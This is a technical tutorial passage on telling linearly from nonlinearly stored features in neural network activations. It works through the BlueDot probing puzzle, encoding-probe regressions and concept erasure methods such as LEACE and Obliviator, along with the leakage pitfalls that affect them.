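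Both probes should be tuned equally thoroughly. If the neural network probe gets a long search over settings while the linear probe keeps a default penalty, the gap is partly due to the search. A quadratic probe with a linear term can always reproduce the linear probe, so if it scores lower, it was poorly trained or had too few samples. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* avoids part of this problem by freezing the best linear map and training only an added nonlinear part, which is similar to the later technique of probing residuals.

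The researcher should train a neural network probe with several random seeds, and test both probes on several splits of the data. They should then take the difference between the two probes' scores on each split and report the spread of those differences. Small differences can easily be noise. In Voita and Titov's tests, changing the seed alone reversed which of ELMo's two upper layers had the higher accuracy.

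Learning curves show whether the gap between linear and nonlinear probes has stopped changing as training data grows. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) compared linear and neural network probes on two datasets about mistakes in mathematics. With 565 examples from one dataset, the neural network scored lower in 11 of 12 comparisons, by up to 0.024 in F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. With 15,384 examples from the other, it scored higher in all 12, by 0.007 to 0.032. The datasets differ in more than size, so the reversal may have other causes. Training both probes on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of one dataset would isolate the effect of size. If the gap is still growing at the full size, it would probably be larger with more data.

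Both the linear and the nonlinear probe should also be trained on control labels. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments on ELMo's first layer, the nonlinear probe's extra flexibility improved accuracy far more on random tags than on real part-of-speech tags.

Both probes should also be run on baselines that use only the input. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) looked for spatial relations, such as which object is on top of another, in the text activations of CLIP, a model that links images and captions. In early layers, a neural network probe found more signal than a linear one, scoring 0.214 on the paper's metric. The same kind of network scored 0.218 from a list of the words in the caption, so the early-layer improvement is not evidence that CLIP had computed the relation. Logistic regression on the word list scored 0.359.

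The same comparison on an untrained network shows how much of the gap comes from the architecture and the input. Ketha and Ramaswamy's quadratic probe scored well above chance on networks with random weights, even though the networks' own answers were at chance. If the untrained network has a gap of the same size, training may not have produced the nonlinear code.

A small gap means little unless the nonlinear probe could have found a larger one. One check is to take two features that linear probes predict almost perfectly and train the nonlinear probe to predict their exclusive or, using the same amount of data. If it fails, it is too weak to support a claim that nonlinear signal is absent.

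### Interpreting the gap

A positive gap that passes these tests shows that the activation contains information about the label that the linear probe did not recover. Under log loss or squared error, the gap can arise simply because the linear probe fits the wrong curve to how the label varies along one direction. For example, if the feature becomes steadily more likely as w·h increases, but does not follow a logistic curve, a nonlinear probe will have a lower log loss but the same AUC. Reporting both log loss and AUC distinguishes this case from one where no direction orders the inputs correctly.

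The gap between linear and nonlinear probes may also come from the choice of label, as it did for the colour of Othello pieces and for subject–verb agreement. Before concluding that a feature is stored nonlinearly, a researcher should look for simpler features whose product gives the label, and check whether linear probes can detect them.

A gap near zero does not by itself show that the feature is linear, because both probes may have missed the same signal. A quadratic probe misses patterns of higher degree, a low-rank probe misses rules with many products, and any flexible probe may fail with little data. If both scores are close to perfect, the feature is linearly decodable. If both are low, only a stronger probe or more data can show whether the information is present.

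Even a large gap does not show whether later layers use the nonlinear signal or what shape the code takes. A low-rank quadratic probe is a starting point for finding the shape. Its rule depends on a few weighted sums of the activation, so the researcher can plot the inputs along those directions and see whether the classes form opposite corners, a band, a ring or something else.

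## A worked example: finding one nonlinearly stored feature

BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* (2026) is a small public case in which investigating a probe gap revealed the geometry of a feature's representation and the neurons that read it. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, trained a network to detect eight yes/no features of short texts. It told competitors that after a certain layer, L, the network represented seven of the features linearly and the eighth in some other way. Competitors had to identify the eighth feature and describe its geometry.

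The network starts with a frozen sentence encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns each text into 384 numbers. A trained head with five layers then gives a separate probability for each of eight features: number, question, colour, food, sentiment, country, person and body part. A text can have several features, as "Should I eat pizza?" is a question and mentions food. The network is about 95% accurate or better on every feature. Layer L has 64 neurons, and its activations are the neurons' values after the ReLU.

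Two solvers who published detailed analyses both identified the feature as "country", but they described its encoding differently. One described it as distance from zero along one direction, and the other as distance from a centre in a plane.

### Checking the gap and the label

For each feature, the axis solver trained a linear probe (logistic regression) and a small neural network on the activations of layer L. For country, the linear probe had an AUC of 0.487 and the neural network 0.987. For each of the other seven features, both probes scored at least 0.995 and differed by no more than 0.001. Since the linear probe works almost perfectly on those seven features at the same layer, its failure on country is unlikely to come from a faulty procedure.

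The plane solver trained a single linear layer to predict all eight features at once, using ten random seeds. Accuracy was about 0.97–1.00 for seven features and 0.445 for country, although the network's own answers about country were 96.4% accurate. The score for country likely fell below one half because of the same effect of balanced data that pushed some of Marks's probes below chance. It does not indicate a reversed linear code, because training would have reversed the weights to match.

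A gap can also come from the choice of label, as it did for the colour of Othello pieces. The axis solver therefore checked whether country was a simple combination of two other features. For each of the 21 pairs of other features, it compared the country label with "both", "at least one" and "exactly one". The best of these 63 combinations agreed with country on 51.2% of texts, which is close to chance. Together, the 63 results also rule out variants such as "food but not person", because they imply that the correlations those variants depend on are close to zero. They do not rule out combinations of three or more features.

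### From a quadratic probe to one axis

The axis solver next tried the simplest kinds of curved code. Assigning each text to the class with the nearer mean activation gave an accuracy of 0.495, as expected if the two classes have almost the same mean. Ranking texts by the length of the whole activation did better, with an AUC of 0.79, because texts that mention a country had shorter activations on average. Distance from zero was therefore informative, though probably more so along some directions than others.

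A quadratic probe can weight each direction separately. The axis solver reduced the activations to their top principal components, added all squares and pairwise products as features, and fitted a logistic regression. The table compares the results with those of simpler rules.

| Rule for predicting country at layer L | AUC |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.487 |
| Length of the activation, shorter meaning "country" | 0.79 |
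| Quadratic probe on 2 principal components | 0.86 |
| Quadratic probe on 8 principal components | 0.973 |
| Quadratic probe on about 12 principal components | 0.99 |
| Main axis of the 8-component quadratic probe | 0.944 |
| Square of the projection onto the food axis | 0.976 |
| Small neural network | 0.987 |

The eigenvalues of the probe's matrix A describe the shape of its boundary. If q₁, …, q₈ are the eigenvectors and λ₁, …, λ₈ the eigenvalues, the quadratic part of the score is

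hᵀAh = Σᵢ λᵢ·(qᵢ·h)²

A negative eigenvalue lowers the score as the activation moves away from zero along that axis. If all the eigenvalues are negative, the probe predicts the feature inside an ellipsoid. Mixed signs give an open, saddle-like surface. If one eigenvalue is much larger in magnitude than the others, the region is close to a flat slab that is narrow along that eigenvalue's axis.

The eigenvalues were −8.47, −2.58, −0.927, −0.831, −0.519, −0.463, −0.073 and 0.704. Seven of the eight are negative, so texts that mention a country lie in a central region with other texts around it. The eigenvalue largest in magnitude, −8.47, is more than three times the size of the next, which suggests that the region is a slab.

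The signs of the eigenvalues are more reliable than their sizes. An invertible linear change of coordinates preserves the numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues, but stretching one axis tenfold divides its eigenvalue by 100. A large eigenvalue could therefore belong to an axis along which the activations hardly vary. To address this, the axis solver predicted country from the main axis alone, with an AUC of 0.944.

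The solver then compared this axis with the linear probes for the other features. The axis had a cosine of 0.874 with the food probe's direction, and no other feature's cosine exceeded 0.384 in absolute value. The squared projection onto the food probe's direction predicted country with an AUC of 0.976. The sign of that projection indicates whether a text mentions food, and its distance from zero indicates whether the text mentions a country.

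An idealised version shows why a linear probe fails. Let f be +1 if the text mentions food and −1 otherwise, let c do the same for country, and let u be the position along the food axis:

| | Country | No country |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 2 |
| No food | −1 | −2 |

These four positions satisfy u = 1.5·f − 0.5·f·c. If food and country are independent and balanced, the covariance of c with u is zero, so the theorem in *LEACE* applies. The real labels are nearly independent and balanced. Of 1,500 texts, 365 mention both, 386 only food, 381 only a country and 368 neither.

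The failure therefore depends on the dataset as well as the network. If every text mentioned food, a threshold at u = 1.5 would identify the countries perfectly. The same threshold with its sign reversed would work on texts without food.

*Solving the BlueDot Puzzle TAIS the Velocity Ring*, another published solution, uses this reversal to describe country as an exclusive or with food. It finds a direction that separates countries within each food group, then multiplies each text's position along it by +1 or −1 depending on whether the text mentions food. This raised a linear probe's accuracy from 0.43 to 0.93. In the idealised version, f·u equals |u|, so this solution and the axis solver's describe the same arrangement. However, the country label itself is not an exclusive or of food with any other feature tested.

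### From one axis to a plane

The plane solver first looked for the fewest neurons that could predict country. A nonlinear probe penalised for each neuron it used reached 96.3% accuracy with seven neurons, compared with 96.7% for a probe that used all 64. Seven dimensions were too many to plot, so the solver plotted the top principal components but saw only a shapeless cloud. The axis solver's plot of principal components showed that texts with a country lay closer to the centre, but it did not reveal the structure either. The principal components also reflect the variance of the other seven features.

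A bottleneck probe solved this problem by using the labels to choose the directions. A learned linear projection reduced the 64 dimensions to k, and a small neural network learned to predict country from those k numbers alone. Accuracy was 0.947 with one dimension and 0.973 with two, and the latter was about the same as with all 64.

The learned projection distorted distances because its two axes had different lengths and met at an angle of 61°. The solver replaced them with perpendicular axes of equal length before plotting the plane. Texts with a country then formed four small clusters near the centre, and texts without one lay farther out. The direction from the centre predicted food with 98.3% accuracy and sentiment with 98.0%, but country with only 46.3%. Distance from the centre predicted country with 94.8% accuracy.

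A disc inside a ring usually can't be separated from it along a single axis. Suppose texts without a country were spread evenly around a circle, and texts with a country filled the inner half of its radius. On any one axis, (2/π)·arcsin(1/2), or one third, of the outer texts would fall within the range of the inner ones. One dimension worked much better than this in the puzzle, which suggests that the outer texts are not spread evenly. Their positions depend on food and sentiment, and food separates them into a left and a right group. Most therefore lie far from the centre along the food axis, so distance along that axis approximates the radius well.

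The scores alone do not show which description is more accurate. Adding a second dimension cut the bottleneck probe's error rate from 5.3% to 2.7%, but differences in how the probes were trained could explain part of the drop. In the axis solver's results, the food axis did as well as the quadratic probe on eight components, but not as well as the quadratic probe on 12 components or the neural network, so some of the signal was probably outside the axis.

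The network's own output provides a more direct comparison. For each text, the plane solver computed the gradient of the country output with respect to the 64 activations. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the activation would alter the output fastest, and computing it requires neither a probe nor the true labels. If the output depended only on the position along one axis, u = w·h, it would be some function g(w·h), with gradient

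g′(w·h)·w

Every gradient would then be a multiple of w and lie along a single line. If the output instead depended on the distance r from a centre in a plane, the gradient at position (p₁, p₂) would be

g′(r)·(p₁, p₂)/r

Each text's gradient points towards or away from the centre, so texts on different sides of the centre have gradients in different directions. Together, the gradients span two dimensions.

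In the puzzle network, two dimensions contained 97.3% of the variation in the gradients. This supports the plane over a purely one-dimensional code, but the total does not show how the variation was divided between them. If most of it was along the food axis, the axis solver's description would still be a good approximation.

The plane the probe found was similar to the one spanned by the gradients, with an overlap of 0.757 on a scale where identical planes score 1 and random planes in 64 dimensions score about 0.18. Across random seeds, the more accurate bottleneck probes had overlaps of 0.68–0.76 and the less accurate ones about 0.33, so a researcher who trained only one probe could easily have plotted a plane that the network hardly used.

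### Editing the radius

The plane solver next tested whether changing the radius changed the network's prediction. The solver changed an activation's position in the plane, kept its other 62 dimensions fixed, and ran the rest of the network. The network predicted a country when the position was inside an ellipse around the centre and no country when it was outside.

The solver also moved each text towards or away from the centre without changing its direction. Moving texts without a country inwards changed the network's country prediction in 82.1% of cases, and moving texts with a country outwards changed it in 99.2%. The other seven predictions changed in only 0.6–1.2% of cases. The ellipse may partly explain why the inward moves succeeded less often, since the same radius can lie inside the boundary in one direction and outside it in another.

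The solver then replaced each text's position in the plane with the average position. The network's accuracy on country fell to 0.501, but its accuracy on each of the other features fell by at most about two percentage points. Food and sentiment can be read from the direction within the plane, so information about them must also have been available to the network elsewhere in the layer.

The plane solver concluded that no usable copy of country remained outside the plane. The result supports this for the network as trained, because its later layers could not recover the answer from the other 62 dimensions. Those dimensions could still hold a copy that the later layers did not use. Training a new nonlinear probe on them would test for such a copy.

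Interventions also somewhat support the axis description. *Velocity Ring*, the solution that describes the code as an exclusive or, used distributed alignment search. This method learns which part of an activation to swap between inputs so that the output changes as predicted. Swapping a single coordinate at layer L was enough to flip the network's predictions. The food axis and the plane are therefore compatible descriptions of what the network uses. The axis gives a simple rule that works for most texts, and the plane adds the elliptical boundary.

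### How the linear signal disappears and returns

Linear probes at different points in the head gave very different results for country:

| Activations | Accuracy of linear probe |
|---|---|
| Layer before L | 0.99 |
| Layer L before the ReLU, 53 mostly negative neurons | 0.981 |
| Layer L before the ReLU, other 11 neurons | 0.476 |
| Layer L after the ReLU | 0.43–0.445 |
| Layer after L | 0.96 |

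Before the ReLU, 53 of the 64 neurons were negative for nearly every text. A linear probe could read country from those negative values, but the ReLU set them to zero, which deleted this copy of the feature. The other 11 neurons kept the radial copy. Distance from the centre predicted country with an accuracy of 0.931 before the ReLU and 0.948 after it.

The ReLU therefore did not create the radial code. The step from the previous layer to these values is linear, so that layer must already have contained both copies.

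A researcher who probed only the layer before L, or the same neurons before the ReLU, would have concluded that the network stored country linearly. That would have been correct for those activations but misleading about how the answer reached the output, because later layers receive almost nothing from the 53 negative neurons, however well a probe can read them. Removing a nonlinearity barely affected Yang and colleagues' probes on Gemma, but here the probe scored almost perfectly before the ReLU and at chance after it.

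The small number of active neurons helps explain two earlier results. The activations of layer L varied mostly along 11 dimensions, which may be why the quadratic probe stopped improving at about 12 principal components. The overlap between the two planes is also less impressive, because random planes overlap more when they are confined to fewer dimensions. The reported baseline of 0.18 matches the root-mean-square cosine between random planes in 64 dimensions, √(2/64). In 11 dimensions, it is √(2/11), or about 0.43.

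The next layer turned the radius back into a linear signal. The plane solver examined the 16 neurons in that layer that mattered most for country. Each neuron responded on only one side of a line across the plane, and its response grew with distance from the line. The responsive sides faced outwards in different directions.

A simplified version shows why adding such neurons gives the radius. Let p be a position at distance r from the centre, and let neuron j compute max(0, nⱼ·p), where nⱼ is a vector of length one. With only two neurons, facing in opposite directions along one axis, the sum is |u|, the distance along that axis. With m neurons facing in evenly spaced directions,

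Σⱼ max(0, nⱼ·p) ≈ (m/π)·r

Four neurons give a rough approximation, because their sum varies between r and 1.41r depending on direction. With 16, the sum stays between 5.03r and 5.13r. A later layer can then detect a country with one weighted sum and a threshold. The puzzle network's directions were unevenly spaced, so its boundary was an ellipse instead of a circle.

### Whether the code was deliberate

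BlueDot says that most networks represent features linearly and presents its own as an exception, but does not explain how it produced this network. The axis solver assumed ordinary training and interpreted the shared food axis as superposition that saved space. The plane solver expected that BlueDot had used adversarial training, in which the network learns to do its task while making a second model fail. Here, the second model would be a linear probe for country at layer L. The *Velocity Ring* solution takes no position and notes that its analysis does not show how training produced the weights.

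Saving space is a weak explanation. Layer L had 11 dimensions for eight features, even counting only the neurons that remained active. The previous layer also contained a linear copy of country, so the network gained no obvious advantage by deleting that copy and rebuilding it one layer later.

Attempts to train similar networks also suggest deliberate design. *Can we teach a model to encode a semantic feature on a…* describes a new network with the same encoder and a five-layer head, in which three neurons of the corresponding layer could hold a curved code. When the network was trained only to predict the eight labels, a linear probe still recovered country from the layer with an AUC of at least 0.9996. The AUC fell to 0.57 for one type of curve and 0.67 for another after the solver added an adversarial linear probe, a penalty on correlations between single neurons and country, and several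 losses that made the network use the curve. Because the solver added these together, the comparison does not isolate the adversary's effect, but it does show that training this architecture on this task does not generally remove the linear copy.

*Solving the BlueDot Puzzle TAIS the Velocity Ring* reports a similar difficulty. Its training procedure stored sentiment as a radius in two dimensions of layer L and pushed the classes towards equal means in the rest of the layer. The radius predicted sentiment with a score of 0.98, but a linear probe on the full layer reached 0.93. Stronger adversarial pressure also destroyed the layer's other information.

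BlueDot therefore probably deliberately trained the network to use the nonlinear code, though its published description does not confirm this. Even if the code arose by chance, BlueDot chose the network for a competition that required exactly one such feature. The case shows that a network can rely on a feature that linear probes miss completely at one layer, but not how often ordinary training produces such features.

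## Splitting activations by regression and erasure

A researcher who has labels for several features can split an activation more directly than by training one probe after another. Regression predicts the activation from the labels and measures how much of it each label explains. Erasure removes the information about a feature that linear probes can detect, and the researcher then tests whether other kinds of probes can still detect the feature.

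### Predicting the activation from its features

Let f₁ and f₂ be two yes/no features, each coded as +1 or −1. Every activation then has the form

h = m + f₁·u₁ + f₂·u₂ + f₁f₂·w + r

where m, u₁, u₂ and w are fixed vectors and r is a remainder that averages to zero for each combination of the two features. Yang and colleagues used the same form for shape and colour. The vectors follow from the mean activations of the four combinations. Suppose f₁ marks questions, f₂ marks texts about food, all four combinations are equally common, and their mean activations are these:

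| | Food | No food |
|---|---|---|
| Question | (4, 3) | (2, −3) |
| Not a question | (−4, 1) | (−2, −1) |

The four means sum to zero, so m is zero. Adding the two cells for questions, subtracting the other two and dividing by four gives u₁ = (3, 0). The same calculation for the columns gives u₂ = (0, 2), and for the diagonals w = (1, 1). The features and their product are uncorrelated, so the variance of the activation is |u₁|² + |u₂|² + |w|² plus the variance of the remainder. If the remainder has a variance of 5, the total is 9 + 4 + 2 + 5 = 20, and the shares are 45%, 20%, 10% and 25%. A regression on the two features alone has an R² of 0.65, and adding the product raises it to 0.75.

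Because of the product term, turning a statement into a question moves the activation by (8, 2) if the text is about food but by (4, −2) if it isn't.

A feature can also appear only in a product term. In the idealised version of BlueDot's puzzle, the position along the food axis is 1.5·f − 0.5·f·c, where f is food and c is country. The regression assigns 90% of the variance to food, 10% to the product of food and country, and none to country alone. A regression without product terms would therefore miss country, as the linear probe did. The product term shows that country is represented and that a probe must also use food to read it.

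The method finds only products that the researcher includes. Fifty features have 1,225 pairwise products, and any product with an unlabelled feature ends up in the remainder. The remainder also contains noise and every unlabelled feature, even those represented linearly, so a large remainder is not evidence of nonlinear signal.

When features are correlated, the variance they explain no longer divides uniquely between them. If f₁ and f₂ have a correlation of ρ, dropping f₁ from a regression without products increases the unexplained variance by only |u₁|²·(1 − ρ²), because f₂ accounts for the rest. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and both features add the same vector u. Together they explain a variance of 3.8|u|², but dropping either one increases the unexplained variance by only 0.19|u|², or 5% of that total. If dropping a feature has little effect, the feature may therefore share most of its contribution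 with another.

### The Encoding Probe

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, applied this kind of regression, without the product terms, to language and speech models. They call it an Encoding Probe, to distinguish it from the usual decoding probe. On the speech model wav2vec2-base, their decoding probes identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the phone (the speech sound) with 70.3%, each at its best layer. These scores aren't enough to determine whether speaker or phone accounts for more of the activation, because the tasks differ in difficulty and in number of classes.

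The Encoding Probe puts the features on a common scale. It is a ridge regression that predicts each activation from five sets of features:

- **Acoustics:** 25 measurements of the sound, such as pitch and loudness.
- **Phonetics:** the probability of each phone at that moment.
- **Speaker:** one yes/no entry per speaker.
- **Syntax:** part of speech, grammatical role, position in the sentence and similar properties.
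- **Lexicon:** the word's fastText vector.

The text model, BERT, gets only the last two sets. Shen and colleagues fitted the regression with all the sets, then refitted it without each set in turn, choosing a new penalty each time. A set's contribution is how much removing it increases the unexplained variance, 1 − R², on held-out data. This is one minus the reverse R² of Kutluozen and colleagues, applied to groups of features.

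In wav2vec2-base and a version fine-tuned to transcribe speech, acoustics and phonetics each contributed more than speaker identity at every layer, although speakers were easy to decode. In the top four layers of a version fine-tuned to identify speakers, the full regression explained most of the variance, but it explained almost none without the speaker features. Phonetic features contributed almost nothing in those layers, yet a decoding probe could still identify phones better than a constant guess. But another speaker-identification model, fine-tuned on a different dataset, gave results similar to the base model's.

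The second experiment addressed the old worry that a probe for grammar may only be recognising words. In both BERT and the speech models, removing the syntax features increased the unexplained variance even when the lexical features remained. Shen and colleagues conclude that the models encode syntax beyond what the words explain. However, the fastText vectors used as lexical features only partly capture word identity, which weakens this evidence. A linear classifier predicted part of speech from them with only 62.8% accuracy, whereas Hewitt and Liang's results suggest that a word's identity nearly determines its part of speech. Some of the syntax features' contribution may therefore be word information missing from the lexical features.

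Comparisons between sets also depend on the sets' sizes. The fastText vectors kept about 57% of their contribution when reduced from 100 dimensions to 25, the size of the acoustic set, and 29% when reduced to 10. Shen and colleagues therefore trust comparisons of one set across models more than rankings of different sets. They got nearly the same results when they shuffled a set's values among the examples instead of removing the set, so the smaller number of inputs after removal does not explain the contributions.

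### Removing what a linear probe can read

The second method relies on the theorem in *LEACE*. The earlier argument about average predictions proved half of it, that no linear probe beats a constant guess if the two classes have the same mean activation. To prove the converse, we need only one convex loss for which a linear probe can use a difference in means to beat a constant guess.

Let y be 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and let p be its frequency. The covariance of y with entry hᵢ is p·(E[hᵢ | y = 1] − E[hᵢ]), so it is zero for every entry only if the class means are equal. Under log loss, the best constant guess gives every input a probability of p. At that guess, the gradient of the loss with respect to the probe's weights is

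E[(p − y)·h] = −Cov(h, y)

If the covariance is not zero, changing the weights slightly in its direction lowers the loss, so a linear probe beats the constant guess.

An eraser therefore has to bring the covariance to zero. If it replaces h with Ph + b, the new covariance is P·Cov(h, y), so it succeeds exactly when the matrix P maps the old covariance to zero. Many matrices do this. LEACE, which stands for least-squares concept erasure, is the choice that changes the activations least in mean squared distance. For one feature, with c = Cov(h, y), μ the mean activation and Σ the covariance matrix of the activation (assumed invertible), it is

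r(h) = h − c·[cᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c)

The vector Σ⁻¹c contains the weights of the best linear predictor under squared error. The formula uses these weights to read the feature, then subtracts the result along c, the direction from one class mean to the other. It therefore uses Σ⁻¹c as the reading direction and c as the writing direction.

The earlier example of cats and happiness shows the effect. Let y now be +1 for texts about cats and −1 for others, and let z do the same for happy texts. With writing directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), the activation is (y + z, z). If the features are independent and balanced, c is (1, 0), Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and Σ⁻¹c is (1, −1). The eraser reduces to

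r(h) = h − (1, 0)·(h₁ − h₂) = (z, z)

A happy text about cats moves from (2, 1) to (1, 1), leaving only what happiness contributed. The mean squared change is 1. Setting the first entry to zero would also erase the information about cats, but the mean squared change would be 2.

Deleting the probe's own direction, (1, −1), leaves the sum h₁ + h₂ = y + 2z, from which a linear probe can still predict cats with an R² of 0.2. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, has the same problem. It trains a linear probe, deletes the direction of the probe's weights, and repeats this on what is left. In the example, a second round would remove cats completely, but it would also remove happiness.

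The same thing happens on a larger scale in real models. *LEACE* reports that 20 rounds of INLP for part of speech removed 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and a classifier still did better than always guessing the most common tag. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. In a second test, LEACE erased gender from BERT's embeddings of short biographies. Logistic regression could no longer recover gender, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

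The guarantee applies to the data used to fit the eraser. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a logistic probe trained on those data has an AUC of exactly 0.5 by construction, so this score is not evidence that the erasure worked. A useful test is to apply the fitted eraser to new data.

### Interpreting what is left

To look for nonlinear signal, the researcher applies the eraser to the training and test data and trains a nonlinear probe on the erased training data. If the probe succeeds on the erased test data, the erased activations still contain the feature in a form that linear probes can't use. A linear probe may still have detected the feature in the original activations.

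Monday on the circle of weekdays is a counterexample. A linear probe identifies it perfectly. LEACE deletes the axis through Monday, leaving only each day's position on the perpendicular axis. Monday is at 0 there, Thursday and Friday are at about ±0.43, and the other days are farther from 0, so a nonlinear probe still identifies Monday without error. Researchers have to run both kinds of probe before and after erasure.

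A linear probe may also recover an erased feature within part of the data. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* considers a hospital that shares activations from chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but wants to hide which patients had a chest tube. Tubes are much more common among patients with the diagnosis. Let β be the difference in the frequency of the diagnosis between patients with and without a tube, and let m₁ and m₀ be the mean activations with and without the diagnosis. If a tube made no difference to the mean activation within either diagnosis group, the overall means with and without a tube would still differ by

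β·(m₁ − m₀)

LEACE makes the overall difference zero. Since β is not zero, it must either remove the linear signal for the diagnosis or leave a difference between patients with and without tubes who share a diagnosis. In the paper's experiments, chest tubes remained detectable within the diagnosis groups after LEACE. A variant that equalises the means within each group recovered most of the diagnostic performance lost with LEACE.

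If linear probes can still recover a feature within the groups after erasure, the feature is present as a product with the grouping variable, as country was with food.

### Erasers aimed at nonlinear probes

LEACE matches only the class means. To stop nonlinear probes, an eraser has to match more of the classes' distributions. Kernel erasure, which Ravfogel and colleagues proposed in 2022, maps the activation to a larger set of features, such as products of its entries, and erases linearly there. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) points out that this stops only probes that are linear in the new features. A probe that applies a further nonlinearity to them may still succeed. *LEACE* also cites earlier findings that erasers fitted with one kernel don't generalize well to others.

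Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, look for an orthogonal projection after which the classes have the same distribution. Their method, LEOPARD, minimises the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(v, v′)] − 2·E[k(x, v)]

Here x and x′ are projected activations from one class, v and v′ come from the other, and k measures how similar two activations are. With a Gaussian kernel, the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Approximate matching can leave a small difference in means, so a second version of LEOPARD runs LEACE first.

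A projection can remove only signal that lies in a subspace. Projection would suit BlueDot's puzzle network, where averaging out two dimensions reduced its accuracy on country to chance. Projection fails if the feature is spread over every dimension.

Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, drops this restriction. It trains a series of nonlinear encoders to reduce the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of dependence between the new activation and the feature. With suitable kernels, HSIC is zero only if the two are independent. After the best earlier eraser, nonlinear probes beat the majority-class guess by 8–14 percentage points in two sets of experiments, each covering gender in biographies and two datasets of tweets labelled for race. After Obliviator, the probes scored close to that guess.

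Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, add a decoder that must rebuild the original activation from the erased activation and the feature's true label. The encoder is penalised for any dependence on the feature, measured by HSIC, and keeping information that the label already supplies does not improve the reconstruction. The table gives approximate results from their experiments on biographies. Each range for Obliviator runs from the version trained without profession labels to the one trained with them.

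| Model | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy, Obliviator | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 56–61% | 74% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 56–65% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 57% | 50–70% | 76% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 63% | 66–74% | 81% |

Much of the loss of profession accuracy under Obliviator was therefore avoidable. Simai and colleagues prove that perfect reconstruction and perfect independence together remove the feature and keep everything else, provided the feature was independent of everything else to begin with. Gender and profession are not independent, and training may not reach either ideal. A score near chance also shows only that the probes the researchers tried could not recover the feature. *LEACE* conjectures that blocking every nonlinear probe without damaging the activations requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose, because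 a network could in principle store a feature in encrypted form.

These methods were built mainly for fairness and privacy. A disadvantage of using a nonlinear encoder to study how a network stores a feature is that it produces a new representation instead of a part of the old one. LEACE followed by a nonlinear probe is easier to interpret.

### The atomistic models

*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (Steier, 2026) bears on how to interpret such a test. Atomistic foundation models predict properties of molecules, which depend on composition (which atoms, and in what proportions) and on geometry (how the atoms are arranged). Steier wanted to measure geometric information alone, and so regressed the activations for 2,000 small organic molecules on six composition features, the fractions of five elements and the number of atoms, and subtracted the predictions. Steier fitted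 the regression only on the training part of each cross-validation split.

As a check, Steier tried to predict average atomic mass from the residuals. This is the sum of each element's fraction times its atomic mass, and therefore a linear function of the features that had been removed. Ridge regression had an R² of about −0.003 on every model tested. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, scored between 0.68 and 0.95:

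| Model | Ridge regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| MACE, pretrained | −0.003 | 0.95 |
| ANI-2x | −0.002 | 0.93 |
| ViSNet | −0.003 | 0.89 |
| SchNet | −0.003 | 0.85 |
| MACE, trained on QM9 | −0.003 | 0.71 |
| DimeNet++ | −0.003 | 0.68 |

Steier calls the trees' scores inflated and recommends only linear probes for residuals. This is a sound warning about geometry, because a high score from trees may come from composition. But the trees predicted the mass of held-out molecules, so the residuals must have contained composition in some form. If overfitting were the whole explanation, the cross-validated R² would be near or below zero. Steier also explains that the regression removes only the linear part, so nonlinear functions of composition remain.

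Such a remainder can still determine composition exactly. Suppose composition is a single number z that takes the values −3, −1, 1 and 3 equally often, and the activation is z³. The regression subtracts 8.2·z, which leaves −2.4, 7.2, −7.2 and 2.4. These values have zero covariance with z, so ridge regression cannot predict z from them. But each value occurs for only one z, so a tree can learn the four cases. On this reading, the trees detected a nonlinear trace that was already in the activations before the subtraction.

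Alternatively, the subtraction itself may have put composition into the residuals. Regression residuals depend on each item's true label as well as its activation, and *Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can create signal where none existed. Suppose an entry of 0 or 1 is unrelated to a yes/no label but, by chance, equals 1 for 49% of one class and 51% of the other. Subtracting each class's mean leaves −0.49 or 0.51 in the first class and −0.51 or 0.49 in the second. The differences are tiny, but a decision tree can use them to read the label perfectly. In one of the paper's simulations, this kind of change raised the AUC from 0.52 to 1.00.

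Continuous entries can leak too if their distributions are skewed. Hamdan and colleagues regressed the target out of 100 skewed features that had no relation to it, and a random forest then predicted the target from those features with an R² of 0.23. With normally distributed features, the R² stayed below zero. In a real dataset of speech recordings, regressing out a depression score raised the AUC for diagnosing attention-deficit disorder from 0.71 to 0.91. The AUC still reached 0.84 when they first shuffled each speech feature among the participants, which destroyed any real connection with the diagnosis. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports a smaller improvement after regressing out sex, age and education, and attributes it to the same kind of leak.

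Two tests would help to separate these explanations for the atomistic models:

| Test | If the activations contained nonlinear traces | If the subtraction added composition |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the activations among molecules, then subtract and train the trees | The trees fail | The trees may still succeed |
| Erase composition with LEACE instead of subtracting a regression | The trees still succeed | The trees do much worse |

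The shuffling test can miss a leak that depends on how the activations and composition vary together. In one of Hamdan and colleagues' simulations, regressing out a confounder raised R² from 0.29 to 0.42 through leakage alone, but R² was −0.01 after ordinary shuffling. The LEACE test is more decisive because the fitted eraser takes only the activation as input, so it cannot copy a molecule's true composition into the result. Steier compared the two methods, but with ridge regression, where the models ranked the same for three of four properties.

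If the trees still succeed after LEACE, the researcher can also erase squares and products of the composition features. A large drop in the trees' score would then show that they had relied on those nonlinear functions. The trees may have learned only to recognise individual formulas, since 1,931 of the 2,000 molecules shared their formula with at least one other. The researcher can test this by keeping all molecules with the same formula on one side of the data split.

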